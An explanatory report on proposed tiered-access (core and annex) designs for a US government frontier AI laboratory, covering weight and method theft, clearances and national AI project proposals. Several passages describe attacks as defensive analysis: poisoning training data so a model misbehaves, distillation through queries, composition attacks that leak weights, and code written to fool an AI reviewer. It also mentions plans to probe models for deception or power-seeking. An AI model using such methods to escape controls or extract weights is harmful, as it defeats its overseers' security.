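# Tiered-access and compartmented designs for a government AI laboratory

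## What is a tiered-access AI laboratory, and what is it meant to protect?

A tiered-access AI laboratory is a research organisation that divides its staff, buildings and computers according to how much harm a leak would do, and sets different entry requirements for each part. In some American proposals, the United States government would own the laboratory, which would build frontier models (AI models at or near the highest capability of their time). Its core would hold the model files and sensitive methods, and only people with a government security clearance could work there. Its annex would do research that the laboratory can publish or that would do little harm if leaked, and uncleared people, including foreigners, could join. No government or company appears to have built a frontier laboratory to this design.

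Most of the difficulty is in controlling what moves between the annex and the core. Papers and ideas can move from the annex into the core fairly freely, though the core would have to inspect incoming code for tampering. Before a finding leaves the core, someone who knows what is secret has to read it and decide whether to release it, and a slow review delays everyone in the annex who is waiting for it. Annex staff might also query a core model through a controlled interface without getting access to the model's files. The rule on whether to allow this, and for which models, may be the most consequential in the design.

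Two zones are a simplification. A tier is a level of access with its own vetting, monitoring and permitted assets, and a working laboratory would probably have several. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), an article on export rules at AI companies, has a sample gradation. Most staff would need only a check of their legal status and of government lists. People who query unreleased models, or test them for weapons-related abilities, would face a closer look at their foreign contacts. The hardest scrutiny would fall on the few who could move the model files or switch off a model's safeguards. (The SL5 Standard, a proposed set of security controls for AI developers, grades access in a similar way.)

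### What a thief would want

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a frontier model has terabytes of them. People worry about weights most because a thief who has them needs little else to use the model. The American research organisation RAND (2024), in a study of how to prevent weight theft, identified two other requirements. One is the model's architecture, the layout that the numbers fit into, which a thief might infer from the weights. The other is computing power to run the model, which RAND then put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). By comparison, training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief also escapes whatever monitoring and restrictions the owner had put around the model. The size of the weights helps the defender somewhat, since several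 terabytes leaving a building are easier to notice than a page of notes.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training or running models more cheaply or better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), includes new architectures, ways of cleaning data, techniques for improving a model after its main training, and ways to run it faster. The study cites an estimate that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief can use a stolen method in every model it trains afterwards, while a stolen model becomes outdated. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that obtained this method before publication would not have gained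 a model, but it would have made all its later models more usable.

That advantage depends on who the thief is. A method is of little use without the computers, data and engineers to apply it, so a state with its own AI industry can use a stolen method that a criminal gang would have to sell. Methods are also much harder to protect than weights, because they are in code, documents, slides and people's heads, and the most valuable ones are sometimes the shortest. Experts at the RAND workshop behind the 2026 study thought that something like the attention mechanism, the central idea in today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. This is a particular problem for the core-and-annex plan, because a guarded core can keep files in, but researchers who go to the annex for lunch still know the methods.

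Training data are a lesser target, at least in bulk. Developers scrape much of their data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, as RAND points out, so a rival can often collect something similar. Skill in choosing and cleaning the data is the part worth stealing, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count it, but not raw datasets, among the algorithmic secrets.

An unreleased model that staff can query needs protection even when nobody can copy its files. The internal version is typically more capable and less restricted than the public one, so a user may get outputs from it that no customer could. Queries can also help someone copy the model. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports that OpenAI has suggested the Chinese company DeepSeek did this to it,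 and that researchers recovered whole chunks of an OpenAI model through ordinary queries. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, told the magazine that he knew of no reliable defence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access to a company's code might repeat restricted material to a user who has no right to it.

A tiered-access laboratory is also meant to protect the results of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network. A summary of the scores would show a foreign intelligence service which model is worth stealing. The full transcripts are more sensitive, because they may contain the dangerous material itself where the model succeeded. Just Security notes that these tests could release export-controlled information to whoever runs them, and American law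 treats the release of such information to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country.

### How strong a wall

How much protection these assets need depends on who is trying to take them. RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker that a system should withstand:

- SL1 can probably stop amateurs, such as one person with a few days and up to $1,000.
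- SL2 can probably stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals, on the scale of one skilled hacker with several weeks and $10,000.
- SL3 can probably stop criminal syndicates (ten experienced people, several months, $1 million) and insiders such as a disgruntled employee.
- SL4 can probably stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking services, on the scale of 100 specialists with a year and $10 million.
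- SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, with around 1,000 specialists, years of work and up to $1 billion.

The change of wording at SL5 seems deliberate. RAND's researchers claimed only that a defender could make a reasonable case for such a system. A developer also doesn't have to protect everything at the same level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give separate scales for weights and algorithmic secrets, and allow that a developer might hold weights at level 4 and algorithmic secrets at level 2.

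The main reason to think that a small core is possible comes from Nevo, who told AI Frontiers that most work in an AI laboratory does not require anyone to read the full weights directly. The harshest SL5 rules, he said, would therefore bind only the small groups who work on them. This argument is much weaker for methods, which many more people need in order to do their jobs.

### The American machinery of secrecy

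A government laboratory would inherit a system that the United States built for military, intelligence and nuclear secrets. The system begins with officials classifying information at three levels, according to the harm they could reasonably expect from its disclosure. Information is Confidential if they could expect damage to national security and Secret if they could expect serious damage, according to the rule for government contractors, eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). It is Top Secret if they could expect "exceptionally grave damage", according to the presidential order on classification published by govinfo.

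Only officials whom the government has designated in writing may classify something for the first time, so even valuable model weights are not legally classified until one of those officials decides they are. Anyone who restates classified information in a new form must also mark the result to match its source. A model trained on classified records would presumably take on their classification level, and so might much of its output.

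A security clearance is the government's finding, after an investigation, that a person may be trusted with information up to a given level. President Clinton's order *Access to Classified Information* (Federal Register, 1995) still sets the general standard. Investigators look for loyalty, honesty, discretion and freedom from conflicting allegiances, and any doubt counts against the applicant. The Department of Energy, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, grants its own clearances, called Q (up to Top Secret nuclear weapons data) and L (a lower grade). According to the Institute for Law & AI, a Secret clearance takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence compartments takes six months to more than a year.

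A clearance alone does not give a person access to classified information. The person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, which means that someone already holding the information has determined that the person's task requires it. Laboratory planners also cannot clear everyone just to let the staff mix, because the 1995 order bars agencies from granting clearances merely to ease movement around controlled areas, and the contractor rule forbids firms to build up a reserve of cleared employees. An agency may still make eligibility for a clearance a condition of employment, but each employee would see only the information the job required.

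Compartments close off a body of information even to colleagues with the same clearance. The American system has two main kinds. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) covers material about or derived from intelligence sources and methods. A special access program can add extra controls to any classified information that a senior official judges sensitive enough. The special access program looks like the better fit for a model's training recipe, which is not intelligence. Staff handle SCI in a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF. AI Frontiers describes thick concrete walls, armed guards, computers with no link to outside networks, and zones where even fitness trackers are forbidden. Staff rarely have access to more than one or two of the working areas inside.

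### The citizenship rule and the people it shuts out

Ordinary clearances go only to United States citizens. The 1995 order makes a narrow exception for foreigners with special expertise. For contractors, this exception is called a limited access authorization. The current rule, as shown on eCFR in July 2026, allows these authorizations only in rare cases, when a specific contract urgently needs a person's unique or unusual skills and no citizen who holds or could get a clearance is readily available. A senior official of the contracting agency must approve. The 1995 order also requires that investigators be able to properly examine the previous ten years of the person's life.

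Even then the authorization stops at Secret. It does not cover Top Secret information, nuclear weapons data, intelligence, or the material that protects government communications. It also excludes anything the United States has not judged releasable to the person's own country, which may be the most restrictive condition for AI. The United States would presumably not share a frontier model's weights with China, so a Chinese researcher could not see them. A British researcher could see whatever the United States would share with Britain, but not the weights if officials classified them as Top Secret.

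The head of an agency may make exceptions to the order's limits on foreigners to further "substantial national security interests". A determined director could use this power to bring in a handful of people, but it seems an unlikely way to staff a whole laboratory.

This matters more because many of the best AI researchers in America are not citizens. Just Security reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. A laboratory that applied the usual rules to all its staff would turn many of these people away, and some might go to a foreign competitor. Dropping the rules would give up the protection that was the reason for bringing the work into government. The annex is an attempt to keep some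 of these researchers without giving them access to the weights.

Newer figures measure something else. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracks where AI researchers study and work, found that among authors worldwide at NeurIPS 2024 (a leading AI conference) and similar conferences, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier, according to Just Security. AI Frontiers reports that nearly half of top-tier talent is originally from China, and its accompanying chart also classifies people by where they earned their first degree.

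None of these figures measures how many people a cleared core would exclude. The 70 percent includes naturalised citizens, who can hold a clearance, and Americans who studied abroad. It leaves out American-born researchers who would fail the investigation, or never apply, because of past drug use, which the Institute for Law & AI expects to be a bigger problem in places like Silicon Valley. A planner would want to know what share of the people who now handle weights and training methods at the leading companies could not get a clearance. Those companies do not even publish how many of their researchers come from abroad.

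## Who has proposed a national AI project, and who would be let inside?

The best-known plans for a national AI project hardly mention an annex. They mostly argue that the government should step in, and give less attention to who would be let inside. Samuel Hammond's 2023 plan comes closest to a core with an annex, though he doesn't discuss citizenship. The others either require vetting for every researcher or leave the question of access open.

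### A Manhattan Project with the staffing left blank

The idea reached Congress in November 2024 through the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan advisory panel that Congress created in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. The first of its 32 recommendations that year, according to the government technology site MeriTalk, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or beat people at every kind of thinking.

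They suggested two measures to achieve this. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Pentagon would give the work a DX rating, the top priority in defence procurement, which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. These measures cover money and supplies, but not who would work on the project, where they would work, or what checks they would have to pass.

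Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that the programme would have to rely on contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He noted that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also relied on industrial contractors.

The 2024 recommendation leaves almost everything about access undecided, since either a sealed site in the desert or OpenAI with a bigger budget would fit it. If officials classified the work, the contractor rules would apply, which require clearances and a need to know and exclude almost all foreigners. If they didn't, each company could go on hiring much as it does now.

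Kuiken argued for urgency more from caution than from evidence of a Chinese crash programme. He told his fellow commissioners to assume that China might surprise them at any time, and not to wait for intelligence agencies to report that it had pulled ahead. DeepSeek's success two months after the report made this seem more sensible. But a rival may be close without racing for AGI, and an American crash programme might persuade it to start. Critics also objected that the recommendations contained nothing on AI safety. When Axios asked about losing control of such systems, Kuiken acknowledged the risks and said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government.

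The Commission then turned to other priorities. Its top recommendation in November 2025 was a new agency for economic statecraft that would bring together the offices handling export controls and sanctions, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Kuiken complained in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that such decisions stall at the middle levels of several departments. Export controls are meant to slow China down, whereas the 2024 programme was meant to speed America up.

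The Commission published its next report on 18 November 2026, with 30 recommendations, ten of them priorities, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers "the AI tech stack", the layers of technology on which AI depends. *美國會報告* (2026), from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, highlights measures to protect sensitive data, strengthen semiconductor production and help Taiwan resist pressure. That coverage does not mention a government AGI project.

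### Plans that clear everyone

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired, popularized the idea five months before the Commission took it up. *IV. The Project*, an essay in his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, was mostly a prediction that there would be some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, whether or not anyone liked the idea.

Leopold Aschenbrenner did not think that the government would have to employ the researchers. The cloud companies, the AI companies and the government might form a joint venture, which might work with the Pentagon as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. The leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), and a core team of a few hundred researchers would then move to a secure location. Few other proposals give a size for the core team.

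In his companion essay on security at the laboratories, all research staff would work from a SCIF, hold clearances, take regular integrity tests and accept constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Managers would silo information rigidly, and nobody could run code without sign-off from several people. The data centres would have no connection to outside networks, and Situational Awareness extends this to the computers that run finished models as well as those that train them. This matters a great deal for an annex, because uncleared staff could not easily query a core model through a controlled interface if every machine that runs it is cut off from the outside.

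Aschenbrenner thinks this much secrecy is workable because few people need any one secret. He guesses that only dozens of people at a given laboratory need the key implementation details of a given breakthrough, though more need the basic idea. Nevo says something similar about model weights. By Aschenbrenner's account, thousands of people across the laboratories could access the most important secrets in 2024.

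He is guessing as an insider, and his guess covers one breakthrough at a time. A frontier model combines many breakthroughs, and dozens of people for each might add up to a large part of the research staff. He also points to quantitative trading firms, where an employee could reveal the firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation, yet the secrets mostly don't leak. This suggests that methods can be protected, but because these firms are private, the example supports better security at AI companies at least as much as it supports a government project.

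He argues that the country should accept security that slows the work, because keeping a lead at 90 percent of full speed is better than letting a rival steal everything. A single company might not accept a 10 percent slowdown, because its competitors would gain. The 10 percent is an illustration. He does not estimate how much SCIFs and silos would slow the work, and the comparison changes if they halve the speed, or if a rival would have found the same methods a few months later anyway.

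Aschenbrenner's plan would open up after the dangerous period has passed. Companies would then develop civilian uses privately, as Boeing built military bombers and then used the technology for the 707 airliner. He also wants a coalition of democracies behind the project. Allied researchers would need an exception to the citizenship rule to join the core team.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, gives the fullest treatment of staffing. It draws on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including laboratory researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They would require the project to clear everyone who works on it.

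The Harrises apply it so widely because they worry about leaks through conversation as much as through files. Researchers told them that some single insights could let a rival train a frontier model ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. They would therefore move all of the project's research, including work on algorithms, into guarded buildings. They prefer new sites far from cities, because spies with laser microphones can hide in the noise and traffic of a downtown. They accept that some researchers won't leave San Francisco, but suspect, though nobody has tested this, that many of the best will come anyway because they see the work as a calling.

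Vetting would begin with detailed questions about where a person's family lives and where the person has travelled, and investigators would cross-check the answers. Vetting would continue on the job, with monitoring of communications and, in some cases, inspection of personal phones and laptops. The Harrises say these measures slow research and annoy researchers.

The hard part of the plan is giving foreign researchers access. A senior researcher at a leading laboratory told the Harrises that "well over 50%" of its researchers were foreign-born and that a fairly high share were Chinese nationals. To keep foreign researchers, the Harrises would aggressively expand the use of limited access authorizations, the exception that lets foreigners see classified information. These authorizations only go up to Secret, and officials might well classify the weights as Top Secret. The government would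 then also have to raise that limit, or an agency head would have to use the power to make exceptions.

The Harrises also want to get around the ordinary clearance process. Their interviewees called it too slow for Top Secret work and said that investigators neglect useful evidence, some of it public. The Harrises think private firms could run better checks faster. An executive order would let the government certify the results, link them to access, and authorise laboratories to hire and fire based on them. They say that "cleared" data centre staff need not hold an actual government clearance. A private check could work for guards and technicians, but for anyone who handles classified research, the order would have to change what the government accepts as proof of trustworthiness.

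The Harrises' account of the threat is hard to reconcile with restricting access by citizenship. They write that Chinese intelligence officers put pressure on Chinese nationals and some American citizens through relatives, money and property in China. If so, citizenship is a poor guide to who is at risk. A citizens-only core would admit some people whom Beijing can threaten and exclude, say, a Canadian whom it can't. The alternative is to look at family ties and ethnic background, and the Harrises acknowledge that the project would face constitutional roadblocks.

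The Harrises call the question of what to do with talented researchers who fail the checks one of the hard choices. They mention executive powers and other tools that could help, but blacked out the details in the published version. They expect the project to work with universities and with organisations that audit AI systems, but don't say what access those partners would have. Their published plan therefore describes a vetted group inside the project but no place for the people left outside, who are the reason for an annex.

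Much of this rests on anonymous interviews. The Harrises and a former defence official judge that Chinese intelligence has penetrated all the leading laboratories, but outsiders can't check this. The claim about foreign-born staff is easier to believe because it fits the public data on leading AI researchers in America.

The Harrises propose less centralised ownership than their title suggests. They think the Department of Energy would probably have to lead, because it has expertise in infrastructure, security and supercomputers. But most of the specialists they asked, including people in government, doubted that the government could run such fast-moving work day to day. The companies would do the research in a public-private partnership, and officials would oversee security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command.

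### Sorting the work by risk

Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, began from the work that a laboratory does. In FAI's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) he borrowed the idea of the safety levels used in biology laboratories and proposed three tiers:

- Green covers low-risk work that uses or extends existing large models, including nearly all commercial products. Companies would carry on freely.
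- Orange covers models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4. Companies would disclose their plans to the government in confidence, submit to testing and audits, and keep the weights closed.
- Red covers the riskiest research, including the largest training runs. Companies could do it only in secured data centres that the government owns.

Officials would oversee red work, and the companies would share a roadmap for the most powerful models. Some of the data centres would be top secret and disconnected from outside networks. Project officials at the Department of Energy or another civilian agency, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would oversee the venture.

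Hammond's proposed project would also build testbeds where academics and other outside scientists could study the insides of large models like GPT-4. The testbeds were meant for interpretability, the study of how a model computes its answers. This work was labour-intensive, and too few people doing it had full access to large models. Hammond argued that companies had little commercial reason to pay for it. The government's data centres outside the top-secret sites would mainly support this research.

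Hammond's plan looks much like a core and an annex, with the annex working on models that are no longer the most dangerous. He wrote of participating companies having "the clearance" for Red projects, but did not say which of their employees would qualify or set a rule on foreigners. If the secret data centres followed the usual regulations, foreign researchers would mostly end up in the testbeds, but this is an inference from the regulations, not part of his plan.

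He was more interested in containing dangerous models than in stopping spies, so he wanted government scientists in the core to push models to their limits, look for deception or power-seeking, and even train some models to behave badly on purpose. His most restricted tier would therefore hold some of the experiments that outside safety researchers would most like to see. He does not explain how findings from a Red site would reach the people in the testbeds.

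Parts of Hammond's plan are out of date. GPT-4 was the leading model when he wrote it, and a threshold just above GPT-4 would put almost every current frontier model in Orange or Red. He wanted the thresholds to be adjustable, but so that they could be lowered if someone found a more efficient way to train models. Funding is a bigger problem. Hammond compared an upper estimate of $200 million for training GPT-4 with the Manhattan Project's $24 billion in today's dollars, and thought that several billion dollars would let the government train models beyond anything companies could afford. Two years later, the Harrises cited an expected $300 billion a year in infrastructure spending by the largest cloud companies. They doubted that the government could pay for the whole project, and proposed giving private investors a return on what it produced. This makes a core owned and staffed entirely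 by the government much harder to imagine than it was in 2023.

### The case for an open programme

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at RAND, and Craig Martell, a former chief digital and AI officer of the Defense Department, say they think a national AI project should copy the Apollo programme rather than the Manhattan Project. They estimate that each programme cost about 0.4 percent of national output a year, equivalent to roughly $100 billion a year today. Apollo was a public, civilian programme that trained students and produced technology that industry could use, whereas the Manhattan Project was a secret military effort with one product.

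Chessen and Martell expect AGI to be useful in thousands of settings, more like electricity than like a bomb, so they think the country that gains most will be the one that spreads it best through its economy. They argue that secrecy would hinder this, because people adopt technology they trust and a closed military programme invites suspicion. Their example is nuclear power, which by their count caused only 11 deaths in the United States over 70 years but still lost the public's confidence, in part because people associated it with weapons. The example is weaker than it looks, because the industry had other troubles, including cost. They also worry that a secret project would concentrate power in few hands and push China into a militarised race. China builds power stations much faster than America does, and might win a race that depended on construction.

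The part of their argument that matters most for a tiered laboratory is that ideas about AI have spread quickly and irreversibly since 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. They write that trying to restrict those ideas now will probably fail and will hold back American progress.

Aschenbrenner argues that the leading AI companies hold secrets that haven't yet spread. Until about 2022, he says, laboratories published nearly everything, which is why the basic recipe is common knowledge. Since then the leading companies have stopped publishing their advances, and most frontier progress in algorithms happens inside them. The Harrises think techniques like DeepSeek's are worth hiding. DeepSeek used three fairly simple ones to improve its efficiency more than tenfold, then published them. But it developed them in China, which suggests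 that a rival with good engineers will find many such techniques on its own.

Chessen and Martell seem right about the basic recipe but less convincing about methods from the past year or two. Knowing how long others take to independently rediscover an unpublished method would settle the question, but neither side provides a measurement. If it takes only a few months, restricting access to methods has little benefit and large drawbacks.

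The reply about civilian benefits is stronger. Aschenbrenner and the Harrises both want the technology to reach the market eventually, and the Harrises ask the project to plan an "offramp" for this from the start. The remaining disagreement is about how long the project would stay closed and whether the people in charge would ever open it. The two former officials have a point here, since secrecy makes it hard for the public to judge when the danger has passed.

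Chessen and Martell say that training a model might cost $100 billion by 2027, and that such models would be critical national assets and would need protection from theft. They set no rules for who could handle the models. Their open, Apollo-style programme might therefore still contain a small restricted core, with most of the staff and money outside it.

### Securing the companies where they are

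Another group of writers wants stronger security without a national laboratory. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, November 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of the leading laboratories "as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision". The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, is more cautious. Its *After Mythos*, named after a powerful Anthropic model, recommends that the National Security Agency offer AI developers the help with detecting threats that it already gives to other industries. Participation would be voluntary.

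IAPS also proposes a small pilot of secure inference, in which a trial group would run models under advanced protections to find out whether this is feasible and what it costs. Such a pilot could produce the kind of number that Aschenbrenner's argument about 90 percent speed depends on.

There is a good case for leaving the work in the companies, and some of it comes from people who want a national project. The companies already have the researchers, computers and investors. The Harrises' interviewees doubted that officials could run the research. The Harrises also say that the country needs excellent security at its existing laboratories even if it never starts a national project. Graded vetting of the kind that Just Security sketched could operate inside a private firm without moving anyone to a new site. But RAND, which studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear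 power, chemicals and health care, warned that overly strict rules could limit innovation, shut out small firms and damage American competitiveness.

Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably steal the weights even after a crash effort by private companies to protect them, if it made the theft its top priority. The expert estimated that only something close to a government project would bring the chance of theft below 10%. The government can vet people more intrusively than an employer can, threaten prison for leaks and draw on the intelligence agencies. Companies also have reasons to skimp on security. A former OpenAI researcher told the Harrises that the company's leaders had more to fear from falling behind than from a penalty for bad security, though he called this a guess.

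This seems to favour government help with security over government ownership. Vetting, threat intelligence and legal penalties can all apply to people who work for a private company, as they do at defence contractors. The main evidence that such help would not be enough is the estimate from a single expert, whose reasoning is unpublished.

### What Washington has done so far

As of the end of November 2026, neither any American agency nor the White House's "Super Intelligence Force" appears to have published a plan for a government frontier AI laboratory. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission aims to speed up science with AI, not to build AGI in a restricted laboratory.

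President Trump's administration has also set up a voluntary review, through an executive order of 2 June 2026, in which officials can examine the strongest new models up to 30 days before their public release. Trump had been due to sign a version with a 90-day review in May, but cancelled hours beforehand after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks called him to object, according to *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026). Trump also said that his team would look into giving the public an ownership stake in AI companies, though this would not in itself restrict access to anything.

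National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, from early June, told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to partner with willing companies to secure the companies' most advanced models. The help they can offer includes vetting staff. Officials had also considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from access to frontier models, according to Just Security, which cites reporting by The Information. The industry objected, and the idea stayed out of the June order. Such a ban would have created a core restricted by nationality at every leading company, with no annex for the people it excluded.

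By October the administration had a framework that the legal site Lawfare described as a "de facto" licensing system for AI models. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that officials had not published the text, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The table compares the main proposals. "Open" means available to people without a clearance or equivalent vetting.

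| Proposal | Who is inside | What it protects | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China Commission, 2024, as reported by MeriTalk and Axios | Contractors from leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies; no access rule | Not specified | Not specified |
| Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness, 2024 | A few hundred core researchers at a secure site, cleared and monitored | Weights, algorithmic secrets and all the data centres | Private civilian uses, after the dangerous period |
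| Harris and Harris, 2025 | Everyone on the project, after vetting; some foreigners through wider use of limited access authorizations | Weights, algorithmic secrets, data centres and their supply chains | Products that the project judges safe to sell |
| Hammond, for FAI, 2023 | Participating companies, for Red work; no rule on citizenship | The riskiest research and largest training runs; weights of Orange models | Green work, and testbeds for outside scientists |
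| Chessen and Martell, 2025 | Broad public and industrial participation; no access rule | Very costly models, against theft and manipulation | Most research, education and civilian applications |
| IAPS | Staff of private companies, who stay where they are | Weights and the infrastructure that holds them | The companies' ordinary business |

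## Which parts of frontier model work need the secrets?

A plan to put only a few hundred people in the core depends on a guess about how many people need the secrets the core protects. Aschenbrenner guessed dozens for each breakthrough, and Nevo expected small groups for the weights, but neither went through the work stage by stage. Doing so gives very different numbers for weights and for methods, and the number of people who need the methods determines how large the core has to be.

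People can have different levels of access to a model. Someone who can copy the weights can read the files and move them to another machine. Someone who can only run code on the weights submits a program and gets back the result. Someone who can only query the model types a question and reads the answer. Knowing how a developer trained the model is separate from all of these, since a researcher may know the method exactly without having had access to the weights.

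In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo recommends graded controls of this kind, including for insiders. He suggests limits on how fast data can leave, vetted interfaces between staff and the weights, and networks cut off from the outside for people who need the most flexible access.

A program that can read the weights to compute with them can also copy them to a file. Letting staff "only run code" therefore protects the weights only if someone checks the code first or the machine limits what data can leave it.

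### From raw data to a finished model

Developers begin by collecting text, code and images, removing duplicates and junk, and deciding how much of each kind to use. Hardly any of this needs the weights of a frontier model, though staff may query an existing model to grade documents or write artificial examples. But staff need to know the secret methods for filtering and mixing the data.

Data staff could also do damage without stealing anything. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, warn that an attacker can plant material in training data that later makes a model misbehave. They propose holding all incoming data in a separate staging area until it passes automated screening, with people reviewing anything flagged. They concede that the best current defences don't stop a sophisticated attacker.

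Next, researchers run small-scale experiments. They train many small models, changing one thing at a time (such as the layout of the network or the rule for adjusting the weights), and compare the results. They then use scaling laws, which describe how performance changes with model size, data and computing power, to predict whether an improvement will hold at full size.

A thief would gain little from these small models. Thiergart and colleagues would keep the weights of the most capable models in Weight Enclaves, which are sealed groups of computers, and run research experiments outside them. But the results of the experiments are valuable. If researchers try 40 changes and five of them help, a list of those five would save a rival most of the computing power used in the search. Researchers at this stage therefore need almost no access to frontier weights but a great deal of access to methods.

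For the large training run, engineers spread the weights over thousands of chips, which process the data in batches and adjust the weights after each one, for weeks or months. The system regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that the run can restart after a failure. Engineers watch charts, replace broken hardware and decide when to go back to an earlier checkpoint. Their code has to run on the weights, but the engineers themselves mostly need to see the charts and logs. An engineer looking for a numerical fault might have to inspect the numbers in one layer, which takes far less access than copying the whole file.

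The people who launch the training run do need the recipe. The run's settings include the changes that succeeded in the small experiments, the proportions of the data and the schedule for adjusting the weights. Whoever sets them knows more of the laboratory's methods than almost anyone else, even if that person never sees the weights.

In reinforcement learning, the developer has the model attempt tasks, such as repairing a program, and adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Some staff write the tasks and the checks that score the attempts. They need to read many attempts, because a model can pass a badly written check by a trick, but they can do this by querying the model. Other staff operate the training loop, and their code has to run on the weights. Both groups learn something about the training method.

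Testers can do most evaluations by giving the model questions or tasks and scoring the results. Some tests require more access. If a model refuses to discuss weapons, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who stole it and removed the refusals. They then need a version without safeguards, or permission to train the model further and see what abilities appear. They seldom need to know how the developer built the model, although it helps to know whether the test questions were in its training data.

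Interpretability researchers record the numbers that pass through the network as it runs, change some of them, and see how the output changes. This requires running code on the weights, and some of the work examines the weights themselves. They need to know the model's architecture but not its training recipe. They can do part of the work on older or smaller models, as Hammond proposed for his testbeds.

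To serve a model, engineers load the weights onto many machines and write software that answers quickly and cheaply. A few people control the copying, while the others need code that runs on the weights and knowledge of how to run models, which is separate from the training recipe. Serving also increases the number of places to defend. RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, analysed five environments where weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public access through an interface, and installation on a customer's own machines.

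In the table, "custodians" are the few people who move and back up the weight files. Thiergart and colleagues classify training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), interpretability and running models as work that needs direct access to the weights. The other entries are inferences from what each stage ordinarily involves, and some laboratories would divide the work differently.

| Stage | Copy frontier weights | Run code on them | Query a model | Know the method |
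|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | No | No | Sometimes, to grade or write examples | Yes, for filtering and mixing |
| Small-scale experiments | No | No, small models will do | Sometimes | Yes, much of it |
| Large training run | Custodians only | Yes | For spot checks | Yes; those who launch the run need the whole recipe |
| Reinforcement learning | Custodians only | Yes, to operate the loop; no, to write tasks | Yes | Yes, in part |
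| Evaluation | No | Sometimes, to train the model further | Yes | Rarely |
| Interpretability | No, if the analysis runs beside the weights | Yes | Yes | The architecture, not the training recipe |
| Serving | Custodians only | Yes | Yes | Methods for running the model, not for training it |

### Nevo's claim holds for weights

The table mostly supports Nevo's claim to AI Frontiers that many people need their code to run on the weights, but few need to read or move the files. The magazine originally reported him as saying that any Manhattan Project for AI would require SL5, but corrected this in May 2025. He thought SL5 was necessary only if the project was so strategic that it had to keep out foreign states' top-priority operations.

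He gave no figure for the size of the groups that do need direct access, and in the interview he did not discuss the extra work the arrangement creates. If researchers cannot read the weights, somebody has to check the programs that can. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding inside a Weight Enclave, so a researcher could not run one line, look at the result and then write the next. Every program would have to be tested and cryptographically signed before it ran.

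This is tolerable for stable serving software, but it could severely slow interpretability research, where a researcher may change a program many times in an afternoon. If 100 researchers each submitted five programs a day and each check took 20 minutes, the checks would take 167 hours a day, or about 21 people working full time. Automated review could reduce that workload, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker may write code designed to fool an AI reviewer.

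An attacker who controls the surrounding computer might extract the weights by running several approved operations in an order that leaks them, even if each operation is harmless alone. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. They mention two possible defences: chips that accept operations only in an approved sequence, or larger fixed programs that reviewers have verified as a whole. They say it is an open question whether these are feasible for ordinary training and interpretability work.

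### A limit that stops a terabyte

The last defence is a limit on how much data can leave an enclave. Hardware enforces the limit, so it should hold even if a thief has beaten the other defences undetected. Thiergart and colleagues let each laboratory set the limit according to the size of its model.

Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights, each stored in one byte. The file is then 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. If the enclave allows out 1 gigabyte a day, the whole file takes 1,000 days to leave, or about two years and nine months.

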